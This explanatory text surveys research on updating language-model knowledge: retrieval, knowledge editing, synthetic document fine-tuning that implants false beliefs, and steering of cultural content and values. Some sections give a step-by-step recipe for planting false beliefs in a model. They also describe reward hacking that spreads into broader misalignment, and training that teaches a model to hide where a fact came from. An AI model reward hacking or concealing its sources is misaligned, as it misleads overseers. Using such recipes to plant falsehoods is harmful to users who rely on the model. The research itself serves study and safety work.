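In 2025, Linxi Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to query an external database when a sentence called for a stored fact. They left the returned values out of the training loss, so training did little to make the models memorise them. An operator can change such a fact by editing its database entry. This works best for facts that fit a subject and a relation, such as a person's birthplace. A developer would also have to build the model this way from the start.

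### Half a million real updates

Retrieval also stores facts outside the weights, but it works with an ordinary model. The software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector. It then converts the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and puts them in the prompt. Many systems also use a second model to sort the passages by relevance. Operators can update a fact by replacing the document that contains it.

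In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval with editing and fine-tuning on their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, which contains 506,035 questions and answers based on additions and changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They applied the updates in eight batches to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

They tested two kinds of fine-tuning, both with LoRA. One continued training from batch to batch. The other merged the weights after each batch, taking 75% from the model before the batch and 25% from the model after it. The table gives averages over the five models, in per cent, and compares the time needed to process a question.

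| Method | Updated facts | Reworded questions | Two-step questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 40.1 | 1× |
| Continued fine-tuning | 52.8 | 47.2 | 36.7 | about 1× |
| Fine-tuning with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 47.4 | about 1× |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 48.6 | about 2× |

The editing methods did worse. ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits, and their accuracy on the updates fell close to zero. WISE did about as well as retrieval at first, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. MEMIT avoided collapse when it made 10,000 edits in one batch, but the model then answered fewer of the questions correctly than before editing. Thede and colleagues did not test newer methods such as AlphaEdit or UltraEdit.

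Retrieval's 97.1% score overstates how well it would work in ordinary use, because the system had stored the exact test questions with their answers and only had to find an identical question. The score for reworded questions is a fairer measure, although searching news reports would be harder still. Retrieval also helped little with questions that combined two updates. It found both necessary facts for only about 10% of them, because the question left out the name that connected the two facts. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

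Thede and colleagues list 82% of the questions as unsolved before the updates, so the starting accuracy of 45.4% probably includes credit for partly correct answers.

Continued fine-tuning worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined and was overtaken by fine-tuning with merging, which started out behind but forgot little. On Mistral 7B, continued fine-tuning failed badly, averaging 29.2%. The models were trained on each batch ten times, so repeated passes within a batch do not protect facts from earlier batches. LocFT-BF reached 98.9% on 3,000 WikiBigEdit facts in Llama 3, but those were less than 1% of the collection, and it could train on all of them together.

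### What chatbots use

Companies that run chatbots can combine new model releases with web search and instructions in the prompt. A new release can update millions of facts at once, although some releases, such as Claude Fable 5.2, keep their predecessor's knowledge cutoff. Web search can supply yesterday's news, but it takes extra time and may return an outdated page.

A company can supply a few important facts in the system prompt, a text that it places before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The one for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included the current date and the fact that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris and taken office on 20 January 2025. It also gave the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of January 2025, so the inauguration fell in the last weeks before the cutoff, which the training data covers thinly.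 Anthropic could add the fact without changing any weights. But the model has to process the system prompt in every conversation, so this method works better for a few facts than for half a million.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

These uses of the prompt work only if the model follows new text over its old knowledge. In WikiBigEdit, models given the right answer in the prompt nearly always repeated it. Text in the prompt also easily sways edited models. In the tests described earlier, a passage supporting the old answer usually overrode AlphaEdit's edits.

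The same readiness is a weakness when the text is wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six leading models of the time questions along with altered documents. The models adopted the false information over their own correct answers more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the false value was far from the truth or when they were confident in their original answer. Rejecting implausible values is sensible when a drug dose is misprinted, but it can also make a model reject a true report of something surprising.

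In a well-known example from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. TechCrunch reported that the model insisted the year was not 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and other evidence, it called them fakes and accused him of trying to trick it. He then realised that he had left the model's web search switched off. Once he turned it on, the model found the date and apologised.

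## Can a model be made to believe a new fact?

Gemini 3 rejected true reports about the date because they contradicted what it had learned in training. Editing studies more often find the opposite failure, in which a model repeats a new claim when asked about it directly but does not use it elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether any method does better. They implanted false claims in language models and measured "belief depth", the extent to which a claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training.

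To test whether a model believes a claim, Slocum and colleagues look for three things that usually go with real belief: the model uses the claim in tasks only distantly related to it, keeps to the claim when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. "Belief" is a working term in this research. It implies nothing about consciousness or sincerity, and leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the philosophical sense.

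False claims suit this kind of test because the model can't already have learned them as facts. Safety researchers can also use them, for example, to make a model believe that a test is real or to replace hazardous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

### Writing an imagined world

One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450 °F (232 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C). The method that implanted such claims most deeply is synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF. It works as follows:

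1. Prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each type and writes them.
3. Have a language model criticise and revise each document.
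4. Put a short marker at the start of each of the 40,000 resulting documents, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. Train a finished chat model on the mixture by next-token prediction, using LoRA. The training loss leaves out the marker, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

The description in step 1 answers questions that a bare triple leaves open. For example, if the new fact is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the researchers can decide whether the year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, and write their answer into the description.

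The documents average about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the claims by how strongly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
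| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the imagined world into single-sentence facts and edited those into the weights.

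### Using the claim and defending it

To see whether a model used the cake claim, the researchers gave it tasks that didn't mention the claim. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, because ovens that run hotter wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true fact.

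Prompting and SDF both did well on these tasks, except with egregious falsehoods. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF sometimes changed a model's answers to questions only distantly related to the implanted claim. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave answers consistent with the implanted claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

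The scores for events after the cutoff are less impressive than they look. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was often that nothing had happened, which an unedited model already treated as plausible. The scores also exclude the judge's ambiguous verdicts, so they cover only answers that clearly favoured one side.

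SDF held up better than prompting when the implanted claim was challenged. In one test, the model was told in the system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, as expected, since their weights still held only the true fact. SDF models mostly kept to the claim, and in the debate they often argued back with details from the imagined world.

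More time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it write out its reasoning, for up to about 1,200 tokens, before answering. In one case the reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F and a comparison of the two temperatures, but the model still answered 450 °F. It switched between the implanted claim and the correct one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their beliefs, so later models might behave differently.

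Training worked least well on egregiously false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model evidently still had access to both this law and the correct inverse square law, and the type of question determined which one it used.

### Reading belief from internal states

A model could learn to act on a claim while still representing it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. For a state h, a probe calculates

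P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training finds the vector w and the number b that best separate statements known to be true from those known to be false. The ordinary probes were trained on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims.

The researchers then turned a question about each claim into two statements, one false and one true. For the cake claim, these would give the right temperature as 450 °F and 350 °F. A claim passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. All but the most egregious claims generally passed, whether prompting or SDF had implanted them. But prompted models had abandoned many of their claims when challenged, so an ordinary probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from something the model treats as true only during one conversation.

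The adversarial probes were harder to pass. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, to see whether any direction in the model's internal states exposes implanted falsehoods even on a new topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the claims implanted by SDF, they missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

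If a probe can detect an implanted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one adversarial probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, and the probe may have responded to those words.

How well SDF worked depended largely on how plausible the claim was. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question. On most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in SDF's later success. The likely reason is that implausible claims contradict more of the model's original training text. Twenty million tokens about an invented event after the training cutoff contradict none of it, while the same amount about a false law of gravity contradicts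 every physics textbook in Llama 3's roughly 15 trillion training tokens, and all the facts about orbits and tides that depend on the real law.

### Which documents work

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Belief grew stronger when the documents agreed more closely with the description of the imagined world and stated the claim more directly. How realistic the documents were mattered much less. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference.

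The variety of the documents had a more specific effect. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the texts were paraphrases of the description. A model trained on these did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in distant tasks, which a test with only direct questions would have missed.

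Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For egregious claims, it helped to use more documents and to avoid repeating them. Belief in one such claim was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

Warnings had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted the claims, and only belief in the egregious ones weakened. The only change that prevented belief in every kind of claim was training on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true. The researchers suggest that this training changes how the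 model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

### Why documents may succeed where a local edit fails

AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short object, and a description of an imagined world is hard to split into such pairs. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Writing "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" fixes that, but AlphaEdit takes its key from an internal state that also reflects the preceding words, so the edit may attach the new fact to a long phrase rather than to the subject. Adding many rewordings of each fact didn't reliably help.

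The two methods also set the model different tasks. A local edit has to produce a chosen output for a chosen key, and a shortcut from "cake" to "450" would be enough. With SDF, the model has to predict the next word in thousands of recipes, news reports and manuals that all assume hot ovens, and a shortcut tied to one wording would help with few of them. The documents can also spell out consequences that an edit leaves the model to work out, much as EntiGraph's texts did. Allen-Zhu and Li had already shown, using invented biographies, that varied wording makes facts easier to recall.

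The size of the weight change is probably not the explanation. Slocum and colleagues repeated SDF with rank-one LoRA, which restricts the change in each trained matrix to the same simple form as a ROME edit. One pass through the documents worked poorly, but ten passes implanted the claims strongly. The comparison isn't exact, because LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one. Still, the result suggests that a simple change can produce a deep belief if it is learned from varied text.

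These results don't show that SDF is the best way to correct an office-holder's name. AlphaEdit was designed for single facts, not narratives, and the study didn't include the newer fine-tuning methods that let models recall thousands of edits almost perfectly. SDF is also expensive. Documents for the half a million updates in WikiBigEdit would cost about $40 million at $80 per claim, although plausible facts would need fewer than the full 40,000 documents each.

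### One model for many facts

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to believe whatever fact appeared in a labelled slot in its system prompt, so that each claim would not need its own training run.

The training data consisted mainly of synthetic documents about many false facts. Each document followed a system prompt with its fact in the slot, and only the document counted towards the training loss. Some documents were about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat whatever was in the slot as false. The researchers also added ordinary questions with the slot empty or filled with something irrelevant, which taught the model not to bring up irrelevant facts.

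The researchers then tested Qwen3-8B on facts it had never seen in training. They measured its belief rate, the share of answers that acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source in either the answer or the written reasoning. The original model usually fails this test because it writes something like "according to the provided facts". On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The gain from 100 to 10,000 facts averaged about 0.1 per tenfold increase.

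The exact figures are uncertain. Elsewhere, Sutradhar and Roger report that about 54% of answers followed the fact without citing the prompt after training on 100 facts, and about 76% after 4,000, so the higher figures may include some answers that did cite it. The unseen facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% to 60% over the same range. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, most answers followed the fact, but no more than 20% did so without mentioning the prompt.

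Beliefs from the prompt were also weaker when the user challenged them. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The trained Qwen3-8B still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models given a single fact through ordinary SDF did so more often than the trained Qwen3-8B.

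Sutradhar and Roger tried to improve the results with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that used the fact and never mentioned the slot. The share of conversations in which the model held out rose to 55%. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model could have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more than before. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

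They therefore also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer state into the words it makes more likely, and counted how many of the top ten were words like "false" or "wrong". Just after reading a false fact in the slot, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The trained model, before any reinforcement learning, averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one.

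This is good but limited evidence that the model doesn't internally mark the fact as false. Training also reduced the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become worse at detecting falsehoods there in general. Before reinforcement learning, the count also had almost no correlation with which facts the model would defend.

### When later training exposes a shallow belief

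Even a claim that passes all the usual tests may not affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to reward hack can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, apparently because their training text links cheating with bad character. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this bad behavior in other situations.

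Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile system prompts. But when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

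Another set of documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave more answers that judged actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF at this scale can add a new association but may fail to override an old one, even when the model's answers suggest that it has. They tested one model in one training environment, and reward hacking may be unusually hard to separate from its bad reputation.

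### Side effects

Training on thousands of documents about one subject can make a model mention that subject too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval as a treatment for ALS, a disease of the nervous system. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. The recipe includes the marker and the ordinary web texts to reduce this problem, and they remove most of it.

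Training on a narrow topic also leaves traces of that topic in the model's internal states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training, and could identify the topic from changes in those states at the first few tokens of unrelated text. A fact learned from ordinary training text would probably not leave such a clear trace.

Researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had the opposite problem. Højmark and Scheurer report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that their models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but didn't use it in tasks. To make the fact more prominent, they left out the marker and sometimes the web text. Developers may have to choose between a model that mentions a fact too often and one that doesn't use it enough. Højmark and Scheurer also found that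 2–10% of responses from one model, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into random text, while another model's responses almost never did. Their documents could also be repetitive, with the name "Sarah Chen" appearing 439,000 times at one point.

A more serious side effect is that SDF can change a model's answers about things the documents never mention. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) asked models whether various people, companies and places were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The original Qwen3-14B assigned a 1% chance to Harry Potter being real, which rose to 55% after SDF with documents about the behaviour of AI models. Nutter and colleagues call this effect "reality drift".

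Sutradhar and Roger found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B. They took the average probability the model gave to "real" for real things and subtracted the average for invented things, so a perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938, the model trained to believe facts in its prompt scored 0.842, and models trained on one false fact by SDF averaged 0.620. The SDF models still recognised real things but too often judged invented ones real. Training on many confident accounts of things that don't exist may make models more likely to judge things real in general. Other knowledge can survive better. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes on Llama 3 8B and found that its control beliefs stayed largely stable compared with other categories.

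Nutter and colleagues blame the damage on the usual practice of applying SDF to a finished chat model, which disturbs what the model learned in its chat training. Their remedy, grafting, trains the earlier base model on the documents instead. They then take the resulting change in the weights and add it to the chat model:

new weights = chat weights + (base weights after SDF − base weights before SDF)

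The table shows the average results for five false claims in Qwen3-14B, on scales of 0 to 100. The "real–invented gap" is the same kind of score as Sutradhar and Roger's, multiplied by 100. "Firmness" measures how consistently the model prefers one thing to another. If it chooses an item with probability P, the firmness is |2P − 1|, which is zero when both choices are equally likely.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Real–invented gap | Firmness |
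|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Stopping SDF earlier, when belief was about as strong as with grafting, didn't prevent the damage. Grafting avoided most of it but produced slightly weaker belief. Grafting also requires access to the base model, which companies often don't release.

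The marker from the standard recipe offers some protection without a base model. In the tests with documents about AI behaviour, it cut the average probability that invented things were real from 58.8% to 27.7%. It also lowered the model's score for showing the intended behaviour by about 13 points out of 100.

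## Can a model's cultural content and values be changed?

Most of the claims that researchers edit or implant concern questions with one right answer, such as a baking temperature or the name of a prime minister, but questions about customs usually have several. For example, the fact triple (United Kingdom, typical breakfast, cereal) leaves out the many people in Britain who eat toast, porridge or nothing. The mix of breakfasts depends on age, region and family background, so an accurate triple would replace "cereal" with the proportions for each group.

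A stereotype, like the repeated white-dress weddings in the earlier example, may show only across many answers. Values are even more spread out. The importance a model gives to obedience can affect its advice about a teenager's curfew, its summary of a strike and its ending for a fairy tale, although none of the prompts mentions obedience. ROME and its successors would be impossible to apply here because they need a named subject, and a prompt like "Write me a bedtime story" doesn't have one.

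### Local knowledge that stays unused

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange", but it answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and measures how often models have local knowledge but leave it out unless the prompt states the context.

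Their questions have two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. One question asks whether the user is more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul. In the explicit version, the prompt begins with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". In the implicit version, only the language of the question points to Turkey. The gap is the score on explicit questions in English minus the score on implicit questions in the local language.

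The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. It was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B; for Gemma 2, it was 35 for the 9B version and 22 for the 27B version. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual, on questions in Bengali. The table shows a separate breakdown by country for Gemma 2 9B, in per cent.

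| Country | Language alone | Country stated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 88.3 | 26.2 |
| France | 59.7 | 89.5 | 29.8 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 85.8 | 30.7 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 89.5 | 29.6 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the language of the question helped very little. Even for American answers, the question had to name the country, perhaps because people in many countries write in English.

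A low score without context isn't always a fault. Many Bengali speakers live in India and many French speakers in Canada, so a user's language doesn't show where they live. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions that had no context, which is reasonable when an unknown user asks where they live. But putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question removed most of the gap.

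Stating the country also made the answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 open-ended requests, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. With the country stated, the average similarity between answers rose in all five models, for example from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, also rated the answers as more stereotypical. In the published version, Veselovsky and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental trade-off between local accuracy and variety.

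Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, asked a related question about roughly 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wanted to know whether a model can recall local knowledge better in the local language or in English. Their prompts named the country in both languages, so the test doesn't measure the gap between stated and unstated context. It separates knowledge of a culture from skill in its language:

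knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

The scores are in log-odds, which allow for differences in difficulty. On general questions, the models scored 0.79 lower on average in the local language than in English, so a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly in the local language would have a 69% chance in English. In Chinese, the models scored 0.44 lower than in English on general questions but 0.48 higher on local ones, a knowledge gap of 0.92. The gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. A poor answer in Greek or Telugu may therefore come from a weak command of the language rather than from missing knowledge.

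This calculation assumes that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. If the name of a local dish is harder to recognise in English spelling, the calculation would also count that as an advantage for the local language.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models given further training for Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered local questions better in their target language than in English. Compared with general models, the knowledge gap grew by 0.32 to 0.44 for the Greek and Polish models but shrank by 0.16 for the Persian and Arabic ones. Further training in a language can evidently improve a model's fluency without improving its cultural knowledge as much.

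### Adding a direction to the model's state

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and, at a chosen layer, replaces the state h with

h' = h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and a sets its strength. To compute a vector for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues ran the same questions with and without "I live in Turkey", recorded the state at the last token and subtracted one average from the other:

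v = average state with the sentence − average state without it

If the averages are (3, 1) with the sentence and (1, 2) without it, then v is (2, −1). With a = 2, a state of (0, 4) becomes (4, 2).

Because the original questions had only two options, a vector could have raised the score just by making the model avoid American answers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, in per cent, where guessing would give 20%:

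| Country | Language alone | With steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

Steering helped in every case, though only slightly for France, and it never worked as well as simply stating the country. The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many layers and steering strengths for each country and reported the best result.

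A steering vector computed only from questions about first names raised the score on city questions from 42.6% to 66.7%, and vectors from English prompts worked in other languages. Steering also kept most of the variety in open answers. Across five languages, the average similarity between answers was 0.331 with language alone, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 with the country stated. GPT-4o judged the steered answers less stereotypical than answers to prompts that stated the country in four of the five languages, and more faithful to the culture, also in four, but no people from those cultures rated them.

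But the vectors often produced answers from the wrong culture. When the model was steered towards Turkey and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which comes from Lebanon, Syria and their neighbours. When steered towards Bangladesh, it chose Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India.

### Neighbouring cultures inside the model

Mistakes like these could arise if a model stores neighbouring cultures in overlapping ways. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for such overlap in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their method, Culturescope, has three steps:

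1. Ask the model a question about one culture, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday, and save its internal states for the answer.
2. Insert each saved state into a second prompt that makes the model list related cultural items.
3. Discard items that have little to do with the question.

The researchers then looked for items that the model listed unusually often for one culture. If an item is expected to appear E times by chance and appears g times, its distinctiveness score is (g − E)²/E, so an item expected 4 times that appears 10 times scores 9. They measured how far one culture blurs into another by adding up the first culture's scores for the items that were distinctive of both.

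The overlap was uneven and often followed geography. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, material distinctive of China often also turned up for South Korea. But the effect on answers was small. In a multiple-choice test, Llama chose a wrong answer from the same region 20% of the time, compared with 18% for the average wrong answer from elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues also report a bias towards Western cultures, but one of their main tests for it groups countries by how much text exists in their main language. The "high-resource" group therefore includes non-Western countries such as Algeria, China and Iran along with the United States and Britain.

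Little-documented cultures such as those of Assam and Ethiopia overlapped less with others. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of these cultures. Their overlap score is also a total, so a culture with few recorded items will tend to score low. Such a model would not have much bias about Assam to correct until developers gave it more material about the culture.

### Comparing models with survey answers

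Values are harder to test than customs because no answer is correct. Researchers therefore often compare a model's answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of the survey's questions to four models in four ways. The table shows how much closer each framing brought a model's answers to the survey responses, compared with its answers to the plain questions in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

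| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a national | Model predicts a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language barely improved the results or made them worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, but GPT-5.4's distance from the survey fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because the model gave one answer, while people in a country give different ones. If 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a model that answers "agree" is 0.4 away from the survey.

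*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) avoided this problem by having models estimate a percentage for each option. Using the local language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. This seems to contradict Wedgwood and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and scoring, and the gains were often modest. With GPT-5, stating the country again had more effect than changing the language. For China, the model's match with the survey rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the prompt was in Chinese, and to 0.895 when an English prompt told it to answer as a Chinese person. For Germany, switching to German made almost no difference.

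Direct survey questions can also measure a model's caution instead of its values. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) found that a small Llama model refused to answer 10% of such questions, and 30% when the prompt described a national persona in detail. A Qwen model gave a neutral 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of its answers, whatever country the prompt named.

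### Steering values

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) therefore uses 600 dilemmas instead of survey questions. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days that staff choose themselves, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers, so the model couldn't avoid the question. They also gave matching survey questions and dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam. The survey answers were significantly related to the choices people made in the dilemmas for only six of the ten values, so some of the dilemmas may measure something other than the intended value.

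Sociologists map the values in the survey along two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Dang and colleagues computed a steering vector for each axis in three models with 3 or 4 billion weights. Steering moved the models along the intended axis, but it also moved them 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis for every unit of intended movement.

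The axes are also correlated among people, at 0.47 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned this correlation. But a correlation of that size leaves more than three-quarters of the variation on one axis unexplained by the other. Many countries are therefore secular without being especially self-expressive, or the reverse, and a single vector can't easily move a model to those positions.

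Combining a vector with a country description in the prompt brought all three models closer to the survey than either did alone. In Llama it also reduced the unwanted movement from 0.72 to 0.53. But it lowered general ability. Gemma's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.0% with one form of the combination. The detailed description alone lowered it to 56.2%, so prompts can also have this side effect.

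In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards twelve "Chinese Social Values", including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The Chinese Communist Party promotes the same twelve as core socialist values. The researchers computed steering vectors from dilemmas based on reports in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. To avoid affecting unrelated prompts, they added a vector only when the model's state already pointed far enough in its direction. Vectors computed from the Chinese dilemmas also worked in five other languages.

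Scores for agreement with these values rose by 5.87 points on average, but by only 1.26 in the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B. Three of the 16 combinations of model and language account for half of the total increase. One of them, Mistral 7B in Chinese, started at 63.6, when most others were near 90. Because the dilemmas set each value against short-term or personal gain, a model could score well by preferring decent behaviour in general, without leaning towards specifically Chinese values.

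### One edit in several languages

Steering vectors seem to cross languages more easily than edits do. ROME's formula suggests a reason. For any key k, an edit made at the key k* produces this fraction of the intended change:

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

In the earlier two-neuron example, k* was (1, 1) and C⁻¹k* was (1/4, 1). Suppose k* is the key for a country's English name and (1, 0.2) is the key for its Welsh name. The fraction is then 0.45/1.25, or 36%, so a question in Welsh would receive about a third of the change and might still get the old answer.

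*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) analyses the geometry of such failures in edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It warns that a correction may work in one language and fail in another. It extends this warning to safety corrections, though it didn't test any. It adds that geometric bottlenecks don't explain every failure.

An earlier study, *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), found that ROME and MEMIT have particular trouble with languages that build words from many parts. These languages often add an ending to a name, which changes its last token, where these methods act. Hindi, Tamil and Kannada are also at a disadvantage because they have less training text.

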